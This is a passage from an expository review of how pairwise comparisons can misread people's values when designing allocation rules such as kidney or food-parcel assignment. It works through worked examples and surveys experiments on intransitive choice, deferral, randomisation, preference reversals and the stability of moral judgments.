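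In general, if family has weight w and equality has weight 1 − w, the learned rule has a regret of 1 − 3w/2 and the worst rule has a regret of 1 − w/2. (The main text of the paper gives 1 − w for the worst rule, but the values in its appendix give 1 − w/2.) The two figures converge as w approaches 0, so the more the person cares about equality, the closer the learned rule's regret is to that of the worst rule.

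Regret here is only a measure based on the sum of the weighted values, and Flanigan and Si do not claim that the person would most prefer the rule with the highest total. That total may mean little for someone whose values are hard to trade off against each other. But the person in this example cares nine times as much about equality as about family, so there is little doubt that an even split would suit them better.

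Collecting more answers doesn't help. The model multiplies the evidence by a number for how consistently the person follows it, then converts the result, d, into a choice probability in the same way as Bradley-Terry. If that number is 10, the person above has a d of 0.5 and chooses Ana 62% of the time. A careless person who cares only about family and has a consistency of 1 also chooses Ana 62% of the time, because the evidence for Ana is 0.5 and d is again 0.5. Giving both parcels to Ana is best only for someone whose weight on family is above two thirds, and nobody can tell from the answers whether the person who gave them is above or below that. Flanigan and Si prove that single-case comparisons can never determine the weight of a value that cancels out in this way.

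The result doesn't depend on taking averages. Someone who considered only the background most favourable to each answer would find a full point of equality in favour of Ana and a full point in favour of Ben, which also cancel. But this person has strong considerations on both sides and might well answer "undecided" if the survey allowed it. A forced choice rules out that answer and so removes a clue to the conflict.

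The result also holds with more than two parcels. With ten equal parcels, for every way of handing out the other nine that leaves Ana behind, swapping Ana's and Ben's shares gives one that leaves Ben behind. This argument relies on the symmetry between Ana and Ben. If one of them had greater needs or appeared in more cases, equality could favour that person on balance and so leave some trace in the comparisons. Flanigan and Si prove, for a much wider range of allocation problems, the weaker result that an egalitarian value favours different answers under different backgrounds.

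Pairwise comparisons can fail to reveal a commitment to equal treatment in the same way. Suppose a rule has to choose between two patients, a 30-year-old woman and a 60-year-old, and in another case between an otherwise identical 30-year-old man and the same 60-year-old. Equal treatment requires only that the woman and the man get the same result, so it supports choosing the woman if the rule would choose the man, and the 60-year-old if it wouldn't. Designers can fix this simply by leaving sex out of the descriptions, so that the rule can't distinguish the woman from the man. But leaving out a characteristic doesn't guarantee equality or proportionality, because these depend on how the benefits add up across cases.

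### A wish for balance that looks like favouritism

The second example involves a person with only one value, so there is no value conflict at all. They want Ana to get 60% of the parcels and Ben 40%, perhaps because Ana has a slightly larger household. The value of a rule is minus the sum of the squared differences between the actual shares and these targets:

- One parcel each: −(0.1² + 0.1²) = −0.02
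- Both parcels to Ana: −(0.4² + 0.4²) = −0.32
- Both parcels to Ben: −(0.6² + 0.6²) = −0.72

With two parcels, an even split is the closest the rule can get to the targets. The person is asked who should get the first parcel. If the second goes to Ben, choosing Ana gives −0.02 and choosing Ben gives −0.72, a gap of +0.70 for Ana. If the second goes to Ana, choosing Ana gives −0.32 and choosing Ben gives −0.02, a gap of −0.30. The two gaps average +0.20, so the person favours Ana. By the same calculation, they also favour her for the second parcel.

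A score model fits these answers perfectly by giving Ana a higher score than Ben in both cases. The system then gives both parcels to Ana, with a regret of 0.30, although the person wanted a nearly even split. The gap is larger when Ana would otherwise get nothing, because that outcome is further from the person's targets. The system turns this small difference in the evidence into a rule that excludes Ben entirely.

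The error is easier to see with ten parcels. The rule could hit the targets exactly by giving Ana six and Ben four, for a value of 0. But averaged over all the ways of handing out the other nine, the evidence on each parcel still favours Ana by 0.04, so the system gives her all ten, for a value of −0.32.

This value affects the answers, unlike the equality value in the first example. A system given the information that the person cared about shares could interpret the answers correctly, which is one reason Flanigan and Si propose asking people for their values first.

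### What people assume about the other cases

Both examples require the person to treat all backgrounds alike, whether by averaging the gaps or by taking the largest. This is a strong assumption, because a real respondent is more likely to have a specific background in mind, such as how the parcels are handed out now.

Suppose the person with a weight of 0.9 on equality assumes that the other parcel will go to Ana, as it always has. On each question, giving this parcel to Ben would then produce an even split, so equality counts 0.9 in favour of Ben, while the family value counts 0.05 in favour of Ana. The person chooses Ben both times, and the system gives him both parcels, which is the worst of the four rules. Without the symmetry assumption, the equality value does affect the answers, but the outcome for this person is even worse.

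Something similar happens to the person who wants Ana to have 60% of ten parcels. If they know that she currently gets seven of the other nine, the evidence on each parcel is 0.06 in favour of Ben. They choose Ben every time, so the system gives him all ten, for a value of −0.72. The current practice, under which Ana gets seven or eight, has a value of at least −0.08. The answers correctly showed that Ana should get somewhat less than she does now, but not where the reduction should stop, and a score model cannot represent a stopping point.

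Another respondent might treat each answer as a general policy, so that choosing Ana means choosing her for both parcels, and the comparison is between "both to Ana" and "both to Ben". Both rules score 0 on equality, so the family value determines the answer, and the answer doesn't reveal the person's concern for equality, as under the symmetry assumption.

People may also keep track of their own answers, giving the first parcel to Ana and the second to Ben for balance. If the survey shuffles the questions, these answers will look inconsistent. Flanigan and Si suggest that values about the whole rule may explain some of the inconsistency in pairwise data, and point out that such values can even produce cycles. No score model fits cyclic answers, however many are collected, so the designer at least has a warning. In the two worked examples, a score model fits perfectly, so the designer has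 no such warning.

The symmetry assumption therefore matters for the claim that a value can't be detected from comparisons, but much less for the claim that designers will misread it. A survey could check for the problem by telling people what happened before the choice. If the same person chooses Ben after hearing that the last parcel went to Ana, and Ana after hearing that it went to Ben, at least one of their values isn't separable.

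### Asking about whole rules

The obvious reply is to let people compare whole rules. In the first example, one such comparison would distinguish two people whom no number of single-case comparisons could tell apart. The person who cares mostly about equality would choose an even split over giving both parcels to Ana, and the person who cares only about family would choose the opposite. Flanigan and Si note that voting theorists know a version of this problem with single-case comparisons from committee elections. A voter who wants a committee with both doctors and lawyers can't express this on a ballot that asks about each candidate separately.

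The number of possible rules is a problem. Freedman and colleagues' eight types of patient form 28 pairs, which allows about 268 million different rules that name a winner for each pair. Most systems face far more than 28 cases, so nobody could read two complete rules and judge between them. Researchers have to show people a sample or summary of a rule's outputs.

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, asked people to compare algorithms using samples of their predictions. They recruited 100 crowd workers for each of two scenarios, predicting whether defendants would commit another crime and predicting skin cancer. Each question showed the race, gender and true outcome of ten imaginary people, along with what two algorithms had predicted for each of them. Participants had to choose the more discriminatory algorithm. The two algorithms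 always had the same overall accuracy.

The researchers wanted to know which of four definitions of fairness best matched each participant's choices. In the crime scenario, where an algorithm "flags" people it expects to reoffend, the definitions are:

- Demographic parity: the algorithm flags the same share of each group.
- Error parity: it makes mistakes about the same share of each group.
- False discovery parity: the same share of those it flags in each group would not have reoffended.
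- False negative parity: it misses the same share of each group's actual reoffenders.

In simulations, it took at least 600 randomly chosen questions, out of 9,262 possible ones, to identify which definition a participant was following. The researchers therefore used a method that picks each question based on the previous answers, which reduced the number needed to about 20.

They had predicted that most people would favour equal false positive or false negative rates for defendants and equal accuracy for patients. Instead, demographic parity matched participants' choices best in both scenarios. The result held in a version of the study that explained the other definitions and calculated all the figures for the participants, which makes it less likely that demographic parity matched best only because it is the easiest of the four to check by eye.

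Demographic parity is a value about the whole rule, because whether flagging one more defendant makes an algorithm fairer depends on how many people it has already flagged in each group. So the participants whose choices fit this definition seem to have applied the kind of standard that single-case comparisons can erase or distort, which suggests that Flanigan and Si's examples have practical relevance. The evidence is limited, though. The word "discriminatory" prompts people to compare groups, so the participants' choices don't show that they would give such comparisons much weight when choosing the better algorithm overall.

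The study also looked for one definition per person and treated any departures from it as noise. In a hypothetical example, four of the five defendants in the first group will reoffend, and two of the five in the second.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | flags 3, misses 1 of 4 reoffenders | flags 3, misses none, 1 wrongly flagged |
| Algorithm 2 | flags 5, misses none, 1 wrongly flagged | flags 3, misses none, 1 wrongly flagged |

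Each algorithm makes two mistakes. Algorithm 2 is more discriminatory by demographic parity, because it flags everyone in the first group and only three people in the second. But Algorithm 1 is more discriminatory by false negative parity, because it fails to flag one reoffender in the first group and none in the second. A person who cares strongly about both standards is torn, but has to name one algorithm. If they alternate between the standards over twenty questions, the method assigns them whichever definition best fits their answers. Srivastava and colleagues also kept accuracy equal, which removed another possible conflict, and studied the trade-off between accuracy and equality through separate survey questions.

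### Recovering a performance metric

Computer scientists working on metric elicitation want to learn how a person rates classifiers, which are systems that sort cases into classes such as "cancer" and "no cancer". They use summaries of a classifier's results instead of samples. Each summary is a confusion matrix, a table that counts the correct and incorrect answers of each kind. A performance metric is a formula that turns those counts into a single rating.

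*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) describes methods for learning linear and linear-fractional metrics by asking someone which of two classifiers they prefer. A linear metric is a weighted sum of the counts in a classifier's confusion matrix, and a linear-fractional metric is one such sum divided by another. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) treats each choice between classifiers as a choice between their confusion matrices, and finds the metric with a type of binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible answers.

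For example, suppose the only trade-off is between missed cancers and false alarms, and a doctor thinks one missed cancer is as bad as some number of false alarms between 0 and 16. The doctor first chooses between a classifier that misses one more cancer and one that raises eight more false alarms. If the doctor prefers the false alarms, the number must be above 8, and the next question uses 12. Four answers narrow the range to a width of one false alarm, and each further answer halves it again.

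Comparing whole classifiers can reveal metrics that can't be expressed by scoring each case separately. One example is precision, the share of flagged patients who really have cancer. A single false alarm cuts precision from 100% to 50% if the classifier has correctly flagged one patient, but only to 99% if it has correctly flagged 99. A false alarm lowers precision by an amount that depends on the rest of the classifier's output, so precision isn't separable.

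Summaries can also hide differences that matter to the person being asked. Two classifiers with the same confusion matrix count as equally good, even if one makes all its mistakes on patients from a single group. A doctor who objects to that can't say so unless the researchers provide a separate confusion matrix for each group. Researchers therefore need some idea of the person's values before they start asking, so that they can choose what to include in the summary.

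A more basic assumption is that the doctor has a metric to find. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* calls this the person's "innate performance metric" and reports that the search still works when some answers contain errors. But suppose a doctor is sure only that a missed cancer is worse than five false alarms and less bad than fifteen. They have no real answer to the first question, about eight false alarms, so they must choose arbitrarily. They will have to do this for at least two of the first four questions. The search still ends with a range one false alarm wide, somewhere between 5 and 15, which looks as precise as the result for a doctor with an exact figure in mind. Protection against random error doesn't help, because this doctor has no true figure for the answers to vary around.

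### Conflict between whole rules

People can be torn between two rules as well as between two patients. Flanigan and Si extend their separate tallies of the evidence for each option to whole rules. They prove that if all of a person's values are separable, the person is torn over a single case exactly when they are torn between two rules that differ only in that case. If such a person can't choose between Patient A and Patient B, seeing how the rule treats everyone else doesn't help, because none of their values depends on it.

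A rule can allow compromises that a single case can't, such as alternating between patients like A and patients like B. In this model, alternating doesn't resolve a conflict between separable values. Compared with always choosing A, it changes half the outcomes, which halves the evidence on both sides and leaves it as evenly balanced as before. A person who still welcomes the compromise may hold a further value, that neither years of life nor children should lose every time. That value concerns the whole rule, so single-case comparisons may miss it.

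For someone whose values aren't separable, comparing whole rules can reveal a conflict that doesn't show up in single-case comparisons. Suppose the person with the food parcels gives family a weight of two thirds and equality a weight of one third. If they average over all backgrounds, equality cancels out on each parcel and only the family value remains, so they favour Ana with no sign of conflict. But when they compare a rule that gives Ana both parcels with one that gives one to each person, the family value favours the first rule by 2/3 × 0.5, or one third, and equality favours the second by 1/3 × 1, also one third. The person is exactly torn over the question that matters most for the design of the rule, and if the survey forces a choice, the designer will record a preference for one of the two.

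## Laboratory experiments on choice under conflict

Psychologists and economists have looked for the effects of conflicting values by having people choose among gambles, headphones, marriage partners and road-safety programmes. Each option is usually better than the others in one respect and worse in another, so people face some conflict, though often a mild one.

### Cycles in people's choices

In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May reported an experiment in which 62 college students chose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. Partner x was very intelligent, plain and well off. Partner y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. Partner z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Partner x beat y on intelligence and wealth, y beat z on intelligence and looks, and z beat x on looks and wealth. Seventeen students chose x over y, y over z, and z over x. Coin tosses would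 produce this cycle one time in eight, or for about eight of the 62 students, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

Like the earlier cycle among three patients, this one could come from someone who counts values or from someone who lets a different value decide each question. Each student answered each question only once, so May's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky repeatedly asked people to choose between pairs drawn from five gambles. The gambles ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $22.40 (in 2007 dollars), with the prizes falling in equal steps. Tversky showed the odds as sections of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected people to choose in a cycle, because they would take the bigger prize when comparing neighbours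 but the better odds when comparing the gambles at the two ends, where the difference was easy to see.

Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to intransitive choices. Each of them judged all ten pairs of gambles 20 times, mixed in with other questions. He counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time, and concluded that some participants had intransitive preferences. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found only one statistically significant violation of transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's study over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the reanalysis.

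### A test for mixtures of rankings

Counting majorities has another problem, because a person who switches between rankings can produce a majority cycle even when each ranking is transitive, as in the example of the three patients. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different condition.

Write P(xy) for the share of occasions on which a person picks x over y. If every answer comes from some transitive ranking, then for any three options:

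P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1

This is equivalent to the earlier rule that the three choice rates around a cycle can add up to at most 2, because P(xz) is 1 minus P(zx). Suppose someone picks x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time. If their choices follow transitive rankings, y is above x 10% of the time and z is above y 10% of the time. So at least 80% of the time, x is above y and y is above z, which puts x above z. If they pick x over z only 70% of the time, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is over the limit of 1, and no mixture of transitive rankings can explain their choices.

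This person would have met Tversky's majority criterion, since they chose x over y, y over z and x over z more often than not. A Bradley-Terry model is much stricter than either test. It would require the person to pick x over z about 99% of the time, whereas a mixture of rankings allows any rate from 80% to 100%.

Six of Tversky's eight participants exceeded the limit for at least one set of three gambles. Regenwetter and colleagues found that only one did so by a statistically significant margin, even though Tversky had picked these people for being prone to cycles. They also reanalysed 107 data sets, including May's, that pooled many people's answers, and found significant violations in four, about as many as chance would produce.

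They then ran their own experiment with 18 students, without screening them. The students chose among three sets of gambles: updated versions of Tversky's, money gambles with equal average payoffs, and gambles for gift certificates, such as 40 film rentals or 15 sandwiches. Each student judged every pair 20 times and played one of their choices for real. Of the 54 data sets, only two broke the limit significantly, both from the same person. In simulations, the test detected about 77% of randomly generated violations, so it would probably have detected strong intransitivity if it had been common.

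But very different people can pass this test. Anyone whose choices follow a Bradley-Terry model passes, and so does an indifferent person who tosses coins, with a sum of 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. Someone who never has a transitive preference can also pass. If they follow the cycle x over y, y over z, z over x half the time and the reverse cycle the other half, they too choose each option in a pair 50% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues admit that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also explain their data, but they prefer the simpler model. Their results show that most of these choices don't require intransitive preferences, but they don't show that the participants were moving between conflicting values.

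With five gambles there are ten sets of three, so 20 rounds of answers contain 200 sets in which a student's choices could form a cycle. Coin tosses would produce 50 cycles on average. One student had 55 among the gambles with equal average payoffs and still passed the test. Students averaged about 22 cycles for each set of money gambles but only about five for the gift certificates. Many of them probably knew which certificates they liked, whereas it is hard to care whether one gets a slightly larger prize or slightly better odds. Much of the inconsistency with money may therefore come from near-indifference.

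Birnbaum (2011) points out in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that the statistical test also assumes people sample a ranking at random from the mixture for each choice. A torn person who sticks with one value for a whole session would violate this assumption.

Researchers still disagree about Tversky's pattern. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that several later experiments failed to reproduce it. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications and find that many people's majority choices were intransitive. They explain these choices with a model in which a person compares the gambles one dimension at a time. Switching between rankings could also produce these majorities. Some economists have used response times as well as choices, and claim to have settled the matter in favour of intransitive preferences.

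### Putting off a choice

Forced-choice experiments require participants to choose even when they have no preference. In *Choice under Conflict* (1992), Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir let people put off the choice. They asked students to imagine a shop with a one-day sale. When the shop offered only a popular Sony CD player for $99, 34% said they would wait and learn more about the models. When it also offered a top-of-the-range Aiwa for $169, 46% said they would wait. When the second player was instead an inferior Aiwa at its regular price of $105, only 24% said they would wait.

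These results are hard to explain if everyone has a fixed ranking of the Sony, the Aiwa and waiting. Someone who prefers the Sony to waiting might switch to the better Aiwa when it is offered, but has no reason to start waiting. Tversky and Shafir argue that the good Aiwa creates a conflict between price and quality, while the inferior one makes the Sony look like an easy choice. However, a second bargain might also have made students think that more bargains were available. The students also didn't have to spend any money.

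In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with real goods. They showed students at the University of St Andrews 26 menus, each listing two to five headsets from the same set of five. The prices were similar, but some headsets had a well-known brand and others had better features, such as being wireless. One group had to choose a headset from every menu, while the other could defer by clicking "I'm not choosing now".

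At the end, the researchers drew one menu for each student, who had to choose a headset from it. One student in four won the chosen headset. Winners who had deferred on that menu lost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, while winners who switched from one headset to another lost £4 or £6. Deferring therefore made sense only for students who expected to have trouble deciding or to change their minds.

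About a third of the students who could defer did so at least once, and this third deferred on almost half the menus. Choices fitted a single ranking for 57% of the students who had to choose every time and 71% of those who could defer, counting only the menus on which they chose. This comparison favours the second group, because someone who answers fewer questions has fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of randomly generated answers that would also have fitted a ranking. The corrected figures were 57% and 61%, a gap of four percentage points instead of 14.

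A third experiment, with money lotteries, found no overall difference in consistency between forced and unforced participants. The effect of allowing deferral is therefore small or limited to certain goods. It seems to depend on the person as well. Students also filled in a questionnaire about how easily they make decisions:

| Choices fitted a single ranking | Most decisive third | Least decisive third |
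|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 70% | 47% |
| Could defer | 72% | 78% |

Forced choice had little effect on how consistent decisive people were, but it made indecisive people much less consistent. This fits the idea that people give inconsistent answers when they are forced to choose between options they have no ranking for.

Students' deferrals were also partly systematic. One student chose headset v from a menu of v, w and y, and headset z from a menu of z, w and y, but deferred when offered only v and z, and again when offered all four. Someone who ranks v and z above the others but can't rank them against each other would choose this way. Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested a model in which people choose only if they rank one option above all the others on the menu. It described about 80% of the deferring students better than ordinary rational choice did, although it fitted only 30% of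 them perfectly.

The researchers accept that deferral alone can't prove that preferences are incomplete. In their first experiment, students could try the headsets on before their final choice, so they might have deferred to get information. Students in the second experiment couldn't try them on, but deferred about as often. This makes the search for information a less likely explanation, though some students may have deferred because they disliked deciding.

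Some of the students who were forced to choose may also have worked out what they wanted by answering. The odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, although the students received no new information. A designer could therefore reach different conclusions about the same person from the first five questions than from the last five.

### Choosing at random on purpose

A person with no ranking might also welcome a coin toss. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people to choose between the same lotteries several times. Most participants gave different answers even when the repetitions came one after another and they knew this in advance. Forgetting or changing their minds is a poor explanation for switching back and forth on a question they had just answered. Costa-Gomes and colleagues recount that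 participants were also often willing to pay a small amount for a random device to choose for them.

Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019), in *Revealed Preferences under Uncertainty*, offered people a series of choices between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds. Both could pay the same two amounts. Participants could choose either one or leave the decision to a random device. Half of them used the device more than once.

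The repetition matters because, by the small-improvement test described earlier, exact indifference gives a person a reason to randomise at only one point in the series. Cettolin and Riedl concluded that models with complete preferences could not explain their participants' behaviour.

They then asked for a small payment to use the device. Among the people who had randomised more than once, half always refused to pay and about a third were always willing. Refusing to pay fits a person who can't rank the options and will accept either, since they have no reason to pay for a coin toss. Being willing to pay fits a person who likes to randomise, perhaps as a hedge against making the wrong choice.

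In related work from 2021, Agranov and Ortoleva let people set the probability of receiving each of two lotteries in steps of ten percentage points. People often chose to mix the two, over wide ranges of prizes. Agranov and Ortoleva say this suggests incomplete preferences, but point out that some theories with complete preferences predict the same behaviour, because they allow a person to prefer a mixture to either lottery alone. Someone with such a preference isn't undecided, and a forced choice between the two lotteries leaves out the option they like best.

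These findings challenge the assumption that inconsistency is random error around a fixed score. Some people deliberately give different answers to the same question. Asking them more often measures how they like to mix their answers rather than how strongly they prefer one option.

### Answers that depend on how the question is put

If people have a ranking before anyone asks, different ways of asking should reveal the same one. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic tested this in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They used pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs, such as:

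- Safe bet: a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1.
- Long shot: a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2.

People chose between the two bets in each pair and, separately, put a price on each bet. Many chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students did so for every pair in which they chose the safe bet. Far fewer reversals went the other way, with people choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet, although random errors should produce reversals in both directions.

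A common explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win, since both are in dollars, and don't adjust enough for the odds. When they choose, they give the odds more weight. Neither method obviously measures the true preference.

In a second example, Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic (1988) described two road-safety programmes in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. One would cost $55 million a year and reduce casualties to 500, while the other would cost $12 million and reduce them to 570. When people chose directly, about two thirds picked the programme with fewer casualties. Other people saw the same programmes with one cost missing and had to fill in the amount that would make the two equally attractive. Only about 4% gave amounts that implied they preferred the programme with fewer casualties.

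Filling in the missing cost is essentially the method Keeney and Raiffa recommend for resolving a value conflict. In the kidney example, a person who said that a child counts for seven years would rank Patient A above Patient B. But the same person might choose Patient B in a direct comparison if they consider children the more important value. The two methods would then produce different decision rules from one person's answers, and a designer would need a reason beyond those answers to prefer one method.

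In a 1975 experiment, Slovic asked people to adjust pairs of options until both options in each pair seemed equally valuable, and later to choose between them. People consistently picked the option that was better on the attribute they considered more important. This tie-breaking habit shows how a person can give orderly answers about options they have declared equal.

Slovic drew these findings together in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) as evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering. Some preferences are already settled, since nearly everyone prefers $16 to $4 however the question is asked. Construction is most likely when options are unfamiliar or require a trade-off the person has never made, as is the case with most questions about kidney patients.

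Incomplete preferences might also explain some reversals. Someone who thinks a bet is worth between $3 and $6 could name any price in that range without contradicting a definite preference. Robin Cubitt, Daniel Navarro-Martinez and Chris Starmer (2015) measured such ranges by asking people, for each of a series of cash amounts, whether they were sure they preferred the cash, sure they preferred the lottery, or unsure. But Costa-Gomes and colleagues note that research on whether imprecise preferences are an important cause of reversals has had mixed results.

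### Giving people a chance to revise

People who contradict themselves may have made a mistake they would want to correct. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this with a three-part experiment on 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University.

Participants first saw abstract rules for choosing between lotteries, illustrated with coloured circles. The rules included transitivity and consistency, which requires someone who chooses p over q to do so every time. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. They then made 33 lottery choices, which the researchers had picked to tempt people into breaking the rules. Finally, participants saw each case in which their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. Any of these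 decisions could determine their payment.

About 83% accepted transitivity and 85% accepted consistency. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule, such as one that picks r over p for someone who prefers p to q and q to r. Only about 11% of participants accepted these opposite rules, so most weren't just agreeing to whatever the experimenters proposed. Accepting a rule didn't make people follow it, though. Among those who accepted transitivity, 43% went on to violate it, and for consistency the figure was 46%. Their responses to these conflicts were as follows:

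| Rule | Conflicts | Left as is | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 12% |
| Consistency | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% | 8% |
| All six standard rules | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| All six opposite rules | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards. This supports the view that people have preferences and sometimes fail to act on them, and counts against treating every cycle as evidence that the person has no ranking. Participants who revised were also much more likely to drop the opposite rules than to obey them.

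But a wish to be consistent doesn't show that a person already had a ranking. Someone who picked x over y, y over z and z over x can remove the cycle by changing any one of the three choices. Each change leads to a different ranking, and the person may have had no reason to prefer one of these rankings until they saw the conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck mention that people might value logical consistency even if it doesn't guide their spontaneous choices. One of the 500 participants in their online experiment said the inconsistent choices were "the ones that troubled me most to choose". That person used the rule to settle difficult questions, and someone with conflicting values might well do the same.

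The design also can't identify indifference or a liking for randomising, as the paper acknowledges. A person who was indifferent between two lotteries could choose each of them once, see that this violated consistency and change one answer without giving up anything they preferred. The researchers would have had to ask again some days later to find out whether the revised answers were settled, but the laboratory sessions lasted only about an hour.

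Later work supports only part of the original conclusion. In *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026), Bayle, Dubois and Varaine reanalyzed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. The experiment focused on the rule that someone who picks p from p, q and r should still pick p when r is no longer available. They confirmed that people want to follow the six standard rules, but found evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of them, this rule and transitivity. They found no such evidence for consistency, the rule closest to the test of stability.

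Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of more complicated rules even when somebody points them out. This explanation is plausible for rules about combined lotteries, but less so for consistency, which only requires people to repeat their own choice. The original data also contain only seven conflicts with the opposite of consistency, so any comparison between the two rules is very uncertain. The result for transitivity relies on the original 41 conflicts and still needs its own replication.

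Researchers also disagree about how much the procedure influences people. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the existing methods as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching", since the researchers explain a rule or point out a violation before offering participants the chance to revise. The opposite rules partly address this worry, because participants received the same explanation for them and mostly rejected them. But this doesn't show that participants would have arrived at the standard rules by themselves.

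### From gambles to patients

The results for headsets did not fully carry over to lotteries, so there is little reason to expect the percentages in these experiments to hold for kidney patients. People can compare gambles by multiplying each prize by its odds, but they have no similar calculation for weighing a dependent child against ten years of life, which could make moral answers less consistent. But people may also think harder about a patient than about a gamble worth a few dollars, or have firm principles that settle many cases at once.

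The same behaviour can also mean something different in moral cases. Someone who pays for a coin toss between two lotteries may be hedging or unable to decide, while someone who wants a coin toss between two patients may have a definite view that equal chances are fair. Putting off a choice of headset costs a pound at most, but a patient may die if a kidney is left unassigned, so a person who would defer in the laboratory might feel obliged to choose who gets the kidney.

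The experiments are more useful for checking general claims about comparisons. If people rank simple bets differently when they choose between them than when they name a price for each, a designer can't assume that their rankings of patients are independent of the method. The road-safety example suggests that the same problem arises when lives are involved, although those questions were hypothetical.

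Testing whether people stand by their moral choices would require a different kind of revision. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked participants to endorse rules about consistency, which don't favour one lottery over another. They suggest that their method could also work for other principles, including rules for choosing on behalf of a group. For example, researchers could ask people whether a patient's dependent children should count, then show those who say yes the cases in which they considered only years of life. A person who changed those answers would be correcting them to fit a value they hold, which is closer to endorsing a choice than removing a cycle from their choices is.

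## Repeated moral choices and tests of coherence

Boerstler and colleagues repeated some of their kidney questions to test whether people's moral preferences were stable. Later researchers used a similar design with several hundred people.

### The same kidney questions over two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues invited people to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each session. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order of their features to make repeated pairs harder to recognise. They analysed the answers of 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second, excluding anyone who answered fewer than half of the questions.

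Their results can be stated as response instability, the share of a person's answers that differ from that person's most frequent answer. Someone who picks Patient A 16 times out of 20 has an instability of 20%, and the maximum is 50%.

In each study, the researchers meant three of the repeated pairs to be easy and three to divide opinion. One easy pair in the second study set a patient with two elderly dependants and 20 years to gain against a patient with no dependants and five years to gain. Participants departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time on the easy pairs and 12% to 14% of the time on the three controversial pairs. Only one pair in the first study really divided people, and they departed from their usual answer to it 10% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a wider range for controversial cases, 10% to 18%.

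Some participants never changed their answers to the controversial pairs, while others chose each option equally often. Only five of the 52 participants in the second study gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each session's answers and checked how often two models predicted the same choice. In the second study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, and models of two different people about 73%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions, while each within-person model used a single session and so contained more estimation error. Even for a simulated participant who always followed the same rule, models from different sessions agreed only 89% of the time.

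Boerstler and colleagues took the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide. But a person whose weights never change would also score below 89% if they made some random errors.

### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues used a similar design with 1,410 people, of whom 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 in all five. Sessions were about two days apart. Each had 60 comparisons, including six repeated pairs that appeared twice. The patients had eight features, and the researchers varied how many of these pulled in opposite directions:

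- Two pairs had few trade-offs: one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other.
- Two had more: two features favoured each patient and the other four were equal.
- Two had the most: four features favoured each patient.

The feature values in the appendix differ slightly from this plan. One of the easy pairs splits six to two, and one of the hardest splits five to three. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the pairs and was lower for the two with few trade-offs than for the other four.

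The researchers then split the participants at the median twice, once by their stability on the repeated pairs and once by model stability. Model stability measures how well the models fitted to a person's successive sessions agree, after correcting for chance agreement.

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more on their most important feature |
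| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with a more complicated approach |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features, but the weights shifted |

People in the first two groups simplified their decisions as they went, perhaps because they were getting tired or working out what mattered most to them. People in the third group seem to have kept the same complicated approach, which left them with many close calls. People in the fourth group may have judged each case on its own or answered more randomly, and they spent less time on each question than the third group did.

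The evidence that weights shifted in the fourth group is weaker than it looks. The researchers measured the shift by adding up the squared changes from each session to the next, so the total can only rise. Erratic answers would also make the fitted weights change between sessions, even if the person's priorities stayed the same.

People who completed all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. These ratings were furthest from the fitted weights in the two groups with stable answers, where participants named more features as important than they seemed to use when choosing. Some of them may have become stable by ignoring things they cared about, in which case their stable answers would still fail the test of endorsement. This evidence is tentative, because the difference was only borderline significant and did not appear when people ranked the features or described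 their strategy in words. Interviews are better suited to finding out what people ignored and why.

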